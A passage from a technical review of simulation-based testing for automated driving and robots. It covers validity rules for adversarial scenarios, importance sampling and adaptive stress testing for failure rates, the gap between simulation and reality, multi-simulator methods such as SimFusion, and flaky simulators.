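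Dynasto found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the adversary alone, although one passage in the paper gives 78% for the second of the two controllers tested. An adversary from earlier work that was rewarded for every crash, valid or not, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm evolving fixed manoeuvres, while the adversary trained with the validity rules found more. Because it was rewarded for every crash, the earlier adversary probably learned to cause crashes that the rules then rejected.

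#### From 200 failures to 12 types

After removing near-copies, Humeniuk and colleagues had about 200 failures for each controller. They grouped these by sequence of events, measuring the distance between two sequences as the number of events one must add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. For example, "adversary cuts in, adversary brakes, collision" is at distance 1 from "adversary brakes, collision". A clustering algorithm then linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and found about 12 closely connected groups per controller.

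In videos of the crashes, the ego vehicle often changed lanes into a car beside it, or pulled in so close ahead of another car that the other car rear-ended it. It also failed to brake when the car in front slowed down. In one pattern, the ego vehicle copied the adversary's lane change and hit the adversary from the side. An engineer can review 12 such patterns much more easily than 200 crashes. But the number of patterns depends on settings that the team tuned until the algorithm reproduced the seven groups they had found by sorting about 100 scenarios by hand. Two patterns may also have the same cause in the controller.

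The experiments used a two-dimensional motorway with two lanes and one other car. The controllers trained for only 8,000 steps and received the exact position and speed of both cars, so none of the failures could come from a camera or a detector. The rules cover four of the 24 critical scenarios in ISO 34502. Adding validity to the reward clearly helped in this simple setting, but the team has not yet tried it on a complete driving system and names CARLA as a next step.

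### Who judges realism

Rules like these need to be checked against human judgement, and Humeniuk and colleagues calibrated theirs on 50 scenarios that people had labelled. Human judges do not always agree with automatic checks or with one another. In 2023, Riccio and Tonella studied five tools that generate test images for image classifiers, using 220 people as judges. About 84% of the images were valid, meaning that they were still recognisable as the kind of image the classifier should handle, but some of these no longer matched their labels. Automatic validity checkers agreed with the people about 78% of the time and did worse on complex images.

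In 2024, Birchler and colleagues used virtual reality to show simulated driving tests to 50 people. Participants' judgments of a test's safety and realism varied with its complexity and with whether they could interact with the car. Older and younger participants also judged realism differently. A realism score from a small panel therefore depends partly on who is on the panel and how they experience the test.

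Language models are a cheaper way to judge realism. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reality Bites*, took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a dataset that the *DeepQTest* tool generated under realism constraints. They made 512 variants by raising or lowering one property of the other vehicle, such as its position or speed, by 1%. They replayed the variants and judged all of them realistic. They then gave each model the vehicles' positions, rotations and speeds at half-second intervals, with a short description of the road and weather, and asked it ten times whether the scenario was realistic. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, repeated the test with newer models.

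| Year of study | Model | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 79.5% |
| 2024 | Llama2-13B | 65.7% |
| 2024 | Mistral-7B | 47.0% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 61.3% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% |
| 2025 | Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.6% |

Every scenario counted as realistic, so a program that always answered "realistic" would score 100%. The test measures only how often a model wrongly rejects a realistic scenario. Testers have more need to know whether it would catch an unrealistic one, because the judge's purpose is to remove unrealistic crashes.

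GPT-5's low score is also hard to interpret. It is a far more capable model than GPT-3.5, so it may have detected oddities that the dataset's constraints and the human check missed. A 1% change can also be large because it applies to the map coordinates. A car 273 m from the map's origin along one axis moves 2.7 m, which is most of a lane's width if the movement is sideways. Or GPT-5 may have been stricter without good reason. Telling these explanations apart would require scenarios that people had independently marked as unrealistic.

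Wu and colleagues suggest using the models' scores as an objective for scenario generation. This would be risky before such a study, because a search exploits errors in its scoring function.

### Illegal driving

Strict validity rules may hide real hazards. People speed, run red lights and cut in too close, and a tester who accepts only lawful behaviour as plausible will never test how the car copes with such driving. Dynasto discards every crash that follows a cut-in closer than the safe distance, even if such cut-ins are common on real motorways. Li and colleagues argue the opposite worry, that testers will reject good systems for failing impossible tests. Their experiments assume that all other road users obey traffic law.

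A tester can address both concerns by judging legality and avoidability separately. The search should include illegal manoeuvres that people make in real traffic, and a resulting crash counts as the car's failure if a competent driver would have avoided it. Traffic models learned from recorded driving can generate these manoeuvres without a hand-written rule for each.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes how Waymo tests its cars in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. The benchmark is NIEON, a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applies the same benchmark to 16 simulated conflicts based on real fatal crashes. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and reduced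 the risk of serious injury by 93%, while the model human prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

If Waymo had excluded every crash that the human driver model could not prevent, it would have removed six of the 16 conflicts, including at least two in which its system avoided the collision. The human driver model made five of those six crashes less severe, so a test can still use these crashes to compare how much harm each driver prevents.

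The same comparison works for the child behind the van. A car that passes the van at 35 km/h hits the child at about 26 km/h, while a car that passes at 50 km/h hits the child at 48 km/h. An oracle that records only whether a collision happened scores both cars the same, but one that records impact speed shows which car drove more carefully, even when neither could have stopped.

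## How likely a generated scenario is

A crash can be valid and still matter little if the situation behind it almost never occurs. Zhang and colleagues use the definition of risk from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a search finds two equally severe collisions, one that would happen once in 10 million miles of ordinary driving and one that would happen once in 10 billion. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have the first every two or three weeks and the second about once in 48 years, so engineers should fix the first one sooner. The second would still matter if every car in the United States ran the same software, because those cars drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year and would have that collision about 300 times a year.

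A list of failures does not supply these rates, because a guided search looks for failures on purpose. In the valet parking study by Sorokin and colleagues, 3.6% of the grid tests failed, compared with 21% of NSGA-II's runs in one example. Even the 3.6% is not a rate for real car parks, because the grid gives every speed equal weight. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) object that methods that look for any crash do not show how likely each one is. Without likelihoods, an engineer cannot tell which crashes to fix first. Li and colleagues describe using long, ordinary drives for the statistics and short critical scenarios to find the causes.

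### Natural distributions

To turn failures into a failure rate, a tester needs the *natural distribution* P(x), which gives the probability that scenario x occurs in real operation. For the crossing, it would give the probability that a pedestrian steps out at dusk, 25 m in front of a car doing 50 km/h. It has to cover combinations of conditions, because the conditions may be related. If 1% of crossings happen at dusk and 10% involve a fast car, 0.1% involve both only if fast cars are as common at dusk as at other times.

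Estimates of how likely a scenario is come mainly from driving logs. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, used logs from two programmes in Michigan, keeping about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. They sorted the data into six situations, such as following another car, and counted how often drivers in each situation chose each of 33 actions (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations). Every second, the simulator draws a random action for each vehicle, using the recorded frequencies for its situation.

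Logs contain very few crashes, so traffic built from them may have an unrealistic crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct for this by giving each simulated driver a small probability, at each time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these probabilities until the mix of simulated crashes matches the mix in real crash data. According to the companion paper, *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement mainly shows that the tuning worked, since the probabilities were fitted to crash statistics.

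Newer generators use crash records more directly. *CRAG*, from *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), steers a traffic model towards the kinds of risk found in human crashes. *CrashSim*, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), retrieves real crashes that suit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. Crash records show how collisions unfold but not how often the same situation ended safely, so they cannot provide failure rates alone.

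### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios from the natural distribution and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, the relative error after N runs is about √((1 − p)/(Np)). When p is 1 in 10,000, getting the relative error down to 10% takes about a million runs, which produce about 100 failures. At PeVi's two minutes a run, a million runs take 3.8 years of computing.

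*Importance sampling* draws scenarios from a different distribution q, in which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Let I(x) be 1 if scenario x fails and 0 if it passes. Then

p = Σ I(x) P(x) = Σ I(x) [P(x)/q(x)] q(x).

The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of the scenario. The tester draws N scenarios from q, adds up the weights of those that fail and divides by N.

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian exactly when three conditions hold, and the conditions are independent:

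| Condition | Natural share | Share under the shifted sampler | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Car faster than 48 km/h | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Trigger distance under 25 m | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001 |

Now 10% of runs fail, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The relative error after N runs is √(0.9/(0.1N)), which falls to 10% at 900 runs. These take 30 hours instead of 3.8 years.

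O'Kelly and colleagues describe the ideal sampler, which draws only failures, in proportion to their natural probability. A single run would give the exact failure probability, but building this sampler requires already knowing that probability.

### Failures the sampler never visits

Suppose the same car also fails to see pedestrians when a low morning sun shines into its camera, and this too has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. If the shifted sampler never draws a low morning sun, the estimate stays at 1 in 10,000 and the calculated error stays at 10%.

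To prevent this, Feng and colleagues require q to be above zero for every natural scenario that could fail. In practice, meeting this condition is not enough. If the sampler draws the morning failure once in 100,000 runs, each such run has a weight of 10. A set of 900 runs will miss it more than 99% of the time. If one does turn up, it adds 10/900 to the estimate, raising it to about 56 times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is too low.

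A common safeguard, *defensive importance sampling*, draws a fixed share of the runs from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, but the 450 natural runs would still have only a 4% chance of including the morning failure. An estimated failure rate is therefore reliable only if the runs cover the different kinds of failure, and its error margin doesn't account for any kind the sampler missed.

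Some recent methods look for several separate failure regions using *normalizing flows*, neural networks that reversibly map a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to a complicated one. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) adjusts the sampler in the space of the simple distribution, where it wastes fewer runs on the unlikely scenarios between two failure regions. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines several flows and pushes them apart so that they spread over different regions.

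### The most likely path to failure

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely way a system can fail, instead of estimating how often it fails. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem. At each time step, an agent chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed, and the simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) states the aim as maximising the probability of a path that ends in a failure.

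The agent's reward at each step is the logarithm of that step's probability. The probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the path's probability. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian either after one large sensor error with a probability of 0.001 or after three smaller errors with a probability of 0.2 each. The total rewards are ln 0.001 = −6.9 and 3 × ln 0.2 = −4.8, so the three smaller errors, which are eight times as likely, earn the higher reward. In the standard version, described in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the agent also receives a penalty equal to the miss distance when a run ends without a failure, which gives it some guidance before it has found any failure.

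The method comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports tests of a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The tests found several categories of near-collision and contributed to the system's certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) then applied the method to cars. Deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than a tree search did, and found them more efficiently. Delecki and colleagues used the same idea to search for lidar failures in bad weather.

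The most likely path may not belong to the most common kind of failure. For example, one kind of failure might have a single path with a probability of 1 in a million, while another has 1,000 different paths, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. The single path is the most likely, but the second kind of failure is 100 times as likely overall. An engineer who fixed only the most likely path would leave most of the risk in place.

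### Rare-event simulation on a motorway

O'Kelly and colleagues tested driving software among five other cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of the I-80 in California. They trained neural networks to imitate drivers recorded on that road. The natural distribution covered the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, and 404 network weights that determined how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the shortest time to collision fell below a threshold.

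The study used the *cross-entropy method* to find a good sampler. This method draws scenarios from the current sampler, picks the most dangerous few per cent, shifts the sampler's settings towards them and repeats. The final sampler produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The scenarios it generated boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind that car 20% faster.

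For a controller that steered from camera images, the team compared 50,000 runs of each method. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with the standard error.

| Time to collision below | Cross-entropy method | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

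The cross-entropy estimates are lower in every row. The rows overlap, since a run below 0.22 s also counts in the others, so chance could explain much of the gap. But the estimates would also tend to be low if the sampler rarely visited some dangerous situations, and the learned starting conditions did have only half the variance of the natural ones.

The runs needed to find the sampler also matter. For a second controller, which used lidar, the search took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the estimate took another 100,000 runs. At the strictest threshold, the standard error was 8.9 per million. Plain sampling with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million, judging by its result with 1.3 million runs. The method saves runs when failures are rarer still or when a tester can reuse the sampler.

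### Changing one driver at a time

Importance sampling becomes unstable when it alters many things at once, because their likelihood ratios multiply. If each altered action has a ratio of 1.1, the weight is about 2.6 after ten actions and 4 × 10¹⁶ after 400. Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore change as little as possible. In their *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment* (NADE), most vehicles behave as in the logs, and at critical moments one vehicle becomes more likely to do something dangerous.

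To choose which vehicle's behaviour to change, the method calculates the criticality of each possible action by multiplying its natural probability by the estimated probability that it leads to a crash. If a driver brakes hard 0.1% of the time and a crash would follow in 20% of cases, the criticality is 0.0002. A cut-in with a frequency of 1% and a crash probability of 5% scores 0.0005. The method adds up the scores for each vehicle's possible actions and changes the behaviour of the vehicle with the highest total. In one test, this altered about 1.7% of the nearby vehicles' actions.

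Estimating one driving model's crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, took 87,400 altered drives of 400 m instead of 43.9 million unaltered ones, about 500 times fewer. Another model needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. This second model crashed in 4.6% of the altered drives. Its natural rate was one crash in 1.54 million miles, so the average crash in the altered drives had a weight of about 3.5 in a million.

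The estimate of which actions are dangerous relied partly on hand-made rules. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced these rules with a neural network that learns when a vehicle should attack. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful steps and joins the critical ones. In one experiment it discarded 99.3% of all steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

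Testing on a two-lane motorway took 91,000 drives in the trained environment, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. A real car running Autoware also drove on two test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic.

Those small numbers are uncertain, because a kind of crash that the sampler produces in 0.5% of tests has a 46% chance of not appearing in 156 tests. The team had this kind of problem during training, when a version of the network that learned from its own attacks underestimated the crash rate. They corrected it by collecting the training data with a fixed policy instead.

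### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues extended the approach to city streets with junctions and roundabouts. In *Part II*, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site at the University of Michigan, taking 936 hours. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The human rate comes from crash records, which leave out many minor collisions, while the simulator counts every contact, so the true gap may be smaller. But under-reporting is very unlikely to account for most of it.

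Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, often enough that plain simulation of 33,000 miles would record about 100 crashes and give the rate to within 10%. The result shows that Autoware drove badly in this traffic, but it is a weak test of whether the method works for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only at certain relative positions of the two vehicles, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it. Such a fault can be worth fixing even if the scenario that exposes it is rare, because the same code also runs in common situations.

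*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) assesses 17 testing studies with engineers from a car company. One of these studies, by Ji and colleagues (2025), starts from real car-following data and looks for rare failures with *subset simulation*, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, for example, is divided into four stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The algorithm finds the most dangerous tenth of natural scenarios, generates variations within that tenth, finds their most dangerous tenth, and so on. In the ideal case, 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in total, would estimate the failure probability with an error of about 10%. In practice it takes more runs, because the variations resemble one another. The algorithm can also discard a failure region early if the scenarios leading to it do not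 look dangerous.

### Light, fog and terrain

These estimates rest on good data about traffic but almost no data about light or weather. Feng, Yan and colleagues used only logs from dry motorways in daylight, and noted that their tests left out weather. The 2023 study varied the other vehicles and the road shape. Liu and colleagues limited their tests to daytime in sunny or cloudy weather, and gave Autoware the exact positions of all objects, bypassing its perception software. None of these Michigan simulations could produce the dusk collision, which results from slow detection. O'Kelly and colleagues did feed camera images to the software, but varied only the other vehicles.

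The distribution of light is the easiest of the missing distributions to obtain, because the sun's height follows from the date, time and place. At 45° latitude in March, the sun takes about 23 minutes to sink from 2° above the horizon to 2° below. A tester still needs to know how many cars and pedestrians are out during those minutes, which can fall in the evening rush hour in a northern winter.

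The likelihood of a scenario with fog is hard to estimate. Weather stations record visibility, but fog can fill a valley and leave a nearby station clear. Drivers also slow down in fog or stay at home, so multiplying the frequency of fog by the frequency of fast driving overestimates how often people drive fast in fog.

No data comparable to the road logs show how often a walking robot will meet a loose grating, an oily ramp or a broken step. A tester can count these hazards in one plant, but a failure rate based on those counts applies only to that plant.

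The conditions that matter most are those with the least data. Suppose dense fog fills one driving hour in 10,000, and a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once in 100 hours. A log of 100,000 hours then contains ten hours of fog and, on average, 0.1 cases of a pedestrian stepping out in fog. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shortage for failures, where there may be only seconds of failure data and tens of thousands of normal examples. A model trained on so little data either learns the noise in it or relies on its designers' assumptions. The paper's method tries to balance the two, but it cannot supply the missing observations.

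Estimating probabilities by counting events in logs can also make a possible event seem impossible because it was never recorded. In NADE, an action that no driver took in a given situation has a natural probability of zero, so the sampler never tries it. But an event that occurs once in 4,700 lane changes has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 14,000. NADE also limits braking to 4 m/s², so no simulated driver brakes as hard as the car in the running example, which brakes at 7 m/s². The estimated crash rate is unbiased for the simulated traffic, but it leaves out every crash that follows an emergency stop by the car in front.

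O'Kelly and colleagues reply that their sampler still finds dangerous scenarios efficiently when the natural distribution is wrong. That is true, but the tester then has a list of failures without a reliable estimate of how often they would occur.

Importance sampling partly helps, because a tester can recalculate the weights without running new simulations. If 3% of crossings happen at dusk instead of 1%, every weight in the worked example triples and the failure rate becomes 3 in 10,000. For fog, the tester can report the failure rate in fog separately from how often fog occurs. If the car hits the pedestrian in 1 in 50 foggy crossings, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 crossings are foggy, the overall rate is between 2 and 20 per million.

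## Whether simulated failures carry over to reality

Importance sampling estimates how often a car would fail in the simulator. An estimate of one collision in 50 foggy crossings holds on a real road only if the simulator correctly models what a camera records through fog and how far the car travels while braking. Running more simulations does not correct errors in the camera or braking model.

A simulator's *fidelity* is how accurately it reproduces real-world sensing, motion and interaction. The *reality gap* is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. This gap can cause a *false alarm*, where the car fails in simulation but would cope on the road, so engineers look for a fault that does not exist. It can also cause *false confidence*, where the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, so nobody looks for the fault.

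In the daylight crossing, the car doing 50 km/h brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 4.3 m short of the pedestrian. On a wet road it might brake at only 5 m/s², need 26.2 m to stop and hit the pedestrian, but a simulator that always gives the tyres dry grip would record a pass. At dusk, the simulator could instead record a collision that would not happen on the road. If it draws the pedestrian darker than a real camera would record them, the software may take one second to react in simulation but only half a second on the road.

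Many simulator errors do not change the outcome of a test. With a trigger distance of 25 m, the simulator could understate the reaction delay by 0.3 s and the real car would still stop in time, but at 21 m, an error of just over 0.02 s would mean that a car that passes in simulation collides in reality. A search for dangerous scenarios moves towards such borderline cases, so its results are more sensitive to simulator errors than those of ordinary test drives. It also favours scenarios that trigger simulator bugs, because crashes caused by a bug score highly.

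### What researchers have compared

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, went through 4,195 publications and found 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in tests of driving systems. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap and 56 only measure it.

The largest group, 109 studies, concerns the realism of scenarios and road users. Of these, 50 deal with traffic, 26 with the validity of test scenarios, 13 with crash scenarios, 12 with pedestrians and similar road users, and only 11 with roads and the environment. Many of the search tools described earlier evolve roads, so their results depend on one of the least studied parts of the simulator. Sensing has received more attention than roads, with 105 studies, 56 of them on cameras alone.

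Nearly all the studies (94%) report some kind of evaluation, but they measure different things. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measures into families, four of which concern the match between simulation and reality: what the sensors record (107 studies), how the driving system behaves (96), how the vehicle moves (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34). Only 61 studies used more than one of these four families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. If a study shows only that simulated fog looks like real fog, we still don't know whether the car would brake at the same moment in both.

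The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work on driving since 2018, so it leaves out legged robots, drones, and carmakers' internal comparisons, which may be the most extensive.

### A model car and its simulated twin

*Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, is one of the few published studies that let a reader compare simulated and physical verdicts test by test. They used the Donkey Car, a self-driving model car at 1:16 scale, on an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. They rebuilt the room and track in the Donkey Car simulator and matched the virtual camera's position, lens and frame rate to the real camera's.

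Three steering networks each drove a physical car and its simulated counterpart for 50 laps without leaving the track. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the two cars, but their positions on the track did. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noisier images and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels may have contributed. A tester who compared only the steering angles would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

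The team then disturbed the camera images with 19 filters, such as blur, fog and changed contrast, each at five strengths. With three networks, this gave 285 tests, each run for one lap in simulation and one on the real track. Combining two of the study's tables gives the verdicts:

| | Physical car passed | Physical car failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passed | 61 | 25 |
| Simulated car failed | 18 | 181 |

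(One table lists 86 simulated passes and the other lists 88, so the second row may be off by a few.) The simulated and real verdicts agree in about 85% of the tests. The study's own figure is 58%, because it counts a match only if both cars failed equally badly and on the same part of the track. About 29% of the tests that passed in simulation failed on the real track, while only about 9% of those that failed in simulation passed there.

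Whether the simulator was too lenient or too strict also depended on the disturbance. When the filters changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the simulated car passed 18 of 45 tests and the physical car passed 7, so the simulator would have been too lenient for a search over lighting. With the weather filters, the simulated car passed 4 of 60 and the physical car passed 7.

These figures have several limits. The team applied the same fog and dusk filters to both cars' cameras instead of driving in real fog or at real dusk, so the study did not test whether simulated weather resembles real weather. Each network had two versions, one trained on simulated images and one on real images, so some of the difference may come from the training. Some mismatches may also be due to chance, because each test was only one lap.

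The team also tested 36 cases of adversarial attack, in which an algorithm computes a faint pattern of pixel changes designed to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated car failed 32 of the 36 tests, but the physical car passed ten of those 32, so those ten simulated failures were false alarms. No attack did more harm on the real track than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues think the noise in real images disrupts the pattern, while clean simulator images leave it intact. If so, a search that fine-tunes its scenarios to one simulator may also produce failures that depend on details missing from the real world.

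Physical tests are expensive, so Stocco and colleagues used the driving network's uncertainty to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real track. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network during each simulated run and recording how much its steering changed. Repeating only the more uncertain half meant 42 physical tests instead of 86, and these exposed 21 of the 25 failures hidden by the simulation. The paper reports 5% missed failures, but this divides the four missed failures by all 86 tests, and they are 16% of the 25 failures. Choosing half the tests at random would have missed about half the failures, so the method is still useful.

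Newer evidence from a full-size robot is more favourable, though it consists of opinions. In the ANYmal study by Khatiri and colleagues, four of eight engineers had marginal concerns about the reality gap and the other four had none. Several said that the simulated failures matched ones they had seen on real robots, and one said they had never seen a failure that the search had not already produced. However, the field trials revealed two new kinds of failure. The engineers also wanted more realistic sensor noise, but unrealistic noise affects the planner less than it would affect a camera system, since walls and gaps are among the easier things to simulate. The study does not report how many simulated failures the team repeated on the robot.

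### Using a second simulator as a check

A tester without a physical vehicle can run the same scenario in two simulators and distrust any failure that appears in only one. Borg and colleagues tried this in 2020 with two industrial simulators and found that the test results agreed poorly, so whether a system seems to have a fault can depend on the choice of simulator.

Simulators can give different results for the same test, so later work uses more than one, on the reasoning that a failure that appears in two simulators is less likely to come from chance in a single run or a peculiarity of one program. *Two is Better Than One* combines the predictions of two simulators, called digital siblings, and checks them against a third simulator that models a small physical car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes MultiSim, which searches for failures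 across several simulators at once.

Agreement between two simulators is stronger evidence of a real failure when they make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly reports a failure in 10% of safe scenarios. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 1% of safe scenarios. If the mistakes come from a shared source, such as the same simplified tyre model, both can be wrong in the same 10%, in which case their agreement adds nothing. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that none of this work has shown that agreement between simulators predicts what a physical car will do.

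### SimFusion

A second simulator can also save time if it is much faster than the first. *SimFusion* applies this idea to two systems that also drive research cars. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, ran in CARLA, which simulates lidar and rigid-body physics, and in a fast simulator that gives the software the exact positions of all obstacles. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG, which models how a car's body deforms, and in the two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad. The fast simulators ran a test 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slower ones.

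The developers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all the matching verdicts were passes, and only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators.

That is much weaker agreement than the percentages suggest. The developers' error rates imply that Autoware failed about 7% of scenarios in one simulator and about 18% in the other. At those rates, two simulators with unrelated failures would still agree on about 78% of scenarios, because Autoware would pass most of them in both. For FrenetiX, unrelated simulators would agree on about 67%, which is more than the real pair did. The developers write that the fast simulators mostly missed failures, but their error rates imply that false alarms were more common. Either way, no more than about a quarter of one simulator's failures also occurred in the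 other.

The developers next trained a classifier on these runs to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether the two simulators would agree. A scenario runs in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. An NSGA-II search generates the scenarios and uses the score from whichever simulator ran them. When the search ends, the developers rerun the failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one and count only those that recur as confirmed.

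The pedestrian scenario has the same three parameters as the running example. A run fails if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while moving. In the second scenario, a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. In the third, FrenetiX changes lanes on a motorway. The table shows confirmed failures out of tests run, averaged over six searches of equal length.

| Method | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Motorway |
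|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 of 663 | 0 of 613 | 6 of 273 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 of 360 | 129 of 320 | 16 of 70 |
| Detailed simulator with a surrogate model | 164 of 310 | 88 of 825 | 37 of 267 |
| SimFusion | 247 of 410 | 177 of 305 | 44 of 118 |

The search that used only the fast simulator ran the most tests in the pedestrian and motorway scenarios but found very few failures, and in the cut-in scenario it found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. SimFusion found the most failures in all three scenarios, and it ran the detailed simulator 31% fewer times than the search that used only the detailed simulator.

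It is less clear that the classifier explains the gain. The best classifiers had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.87 and 0.86 for the two Autoware scenarios and 0.75 for FrenetiX. A program that always predicted agreement would score about 0.88 on Autoware and 0.77 on FrenetiX. SimFusion found 17% more failures on Autoware, and 22% more on FrenetiX, than a version that chose the simulator at random. If the 17% applies to the pedestrian scenario, random choice would have found about 210 failures there, nearly three times as many as the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from mixing the simulators. Perhaps the fast one, with its exact obstacle positions, gives the search a smoother score to follow.

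The count of 247 failures also overstates their variety, because many were similar to one another. The developers grouped the failures from all the methods by features such as speed and closest distance. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone. But its failures were spread much less evenly across the groups, scoring 43% on a measure of evenness, compared with the detailed simulator's 80%.

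SimFusion still missed failures. When its developers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one in the pedestrian scenario and 16% with FrenetiX. About 170 of the 410 pedestrian tests ran in the fast simulator. If most of those passed, each search missed around 30 failures.

All these figures use the detailed simulator as ground truth, since the developers ran no tests on the real cars. For Autoware, CARLA advanced in steps of 0.15 s, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 m in that time, twice the distance that separates a pass from a failure. SimFusion reduces the computation needed to find out what result a detailed simulator would give, but it doesn't narrow the gap between that simulator and the road.

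### Runs that change when repeated

In a single simulator, a test can also pass on one run and fail on another although neither the test nor the software has changed. Programmers call such a test *flaky*. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that repeated runs in CARLA with the same starting conditions and events produced different paths. Simulators such as CARLA use game engines, which do several jobs at once, and these jobs can finish in a different order from run to run.

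Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of flakiness. A test is *hard flaky* if its verdict changes between runs. *Soft flakiness* is the difference between the highest and lowest fitness values over repeated runs, whether or not the verdict changes. If the car stops 0.3 m short of the pedestrian in one run and 1.1 m short in another, the soft flakiness is 0.8 m and the test is not hard flaky.

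One study examined five combinations of simulator and driving system. Depending on the combination, 4% to 68% of randomly generated tests showed notable soft flakiness, and 1% to 74% were hard flaky. Simple lane keeping was the most stable. In one CARLA scenario, the car passed a cyclist safely in one run and hit the cyclist in another, and both runs looked realistic. In a second scenario, the car drove normally in one run, but in a later run it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

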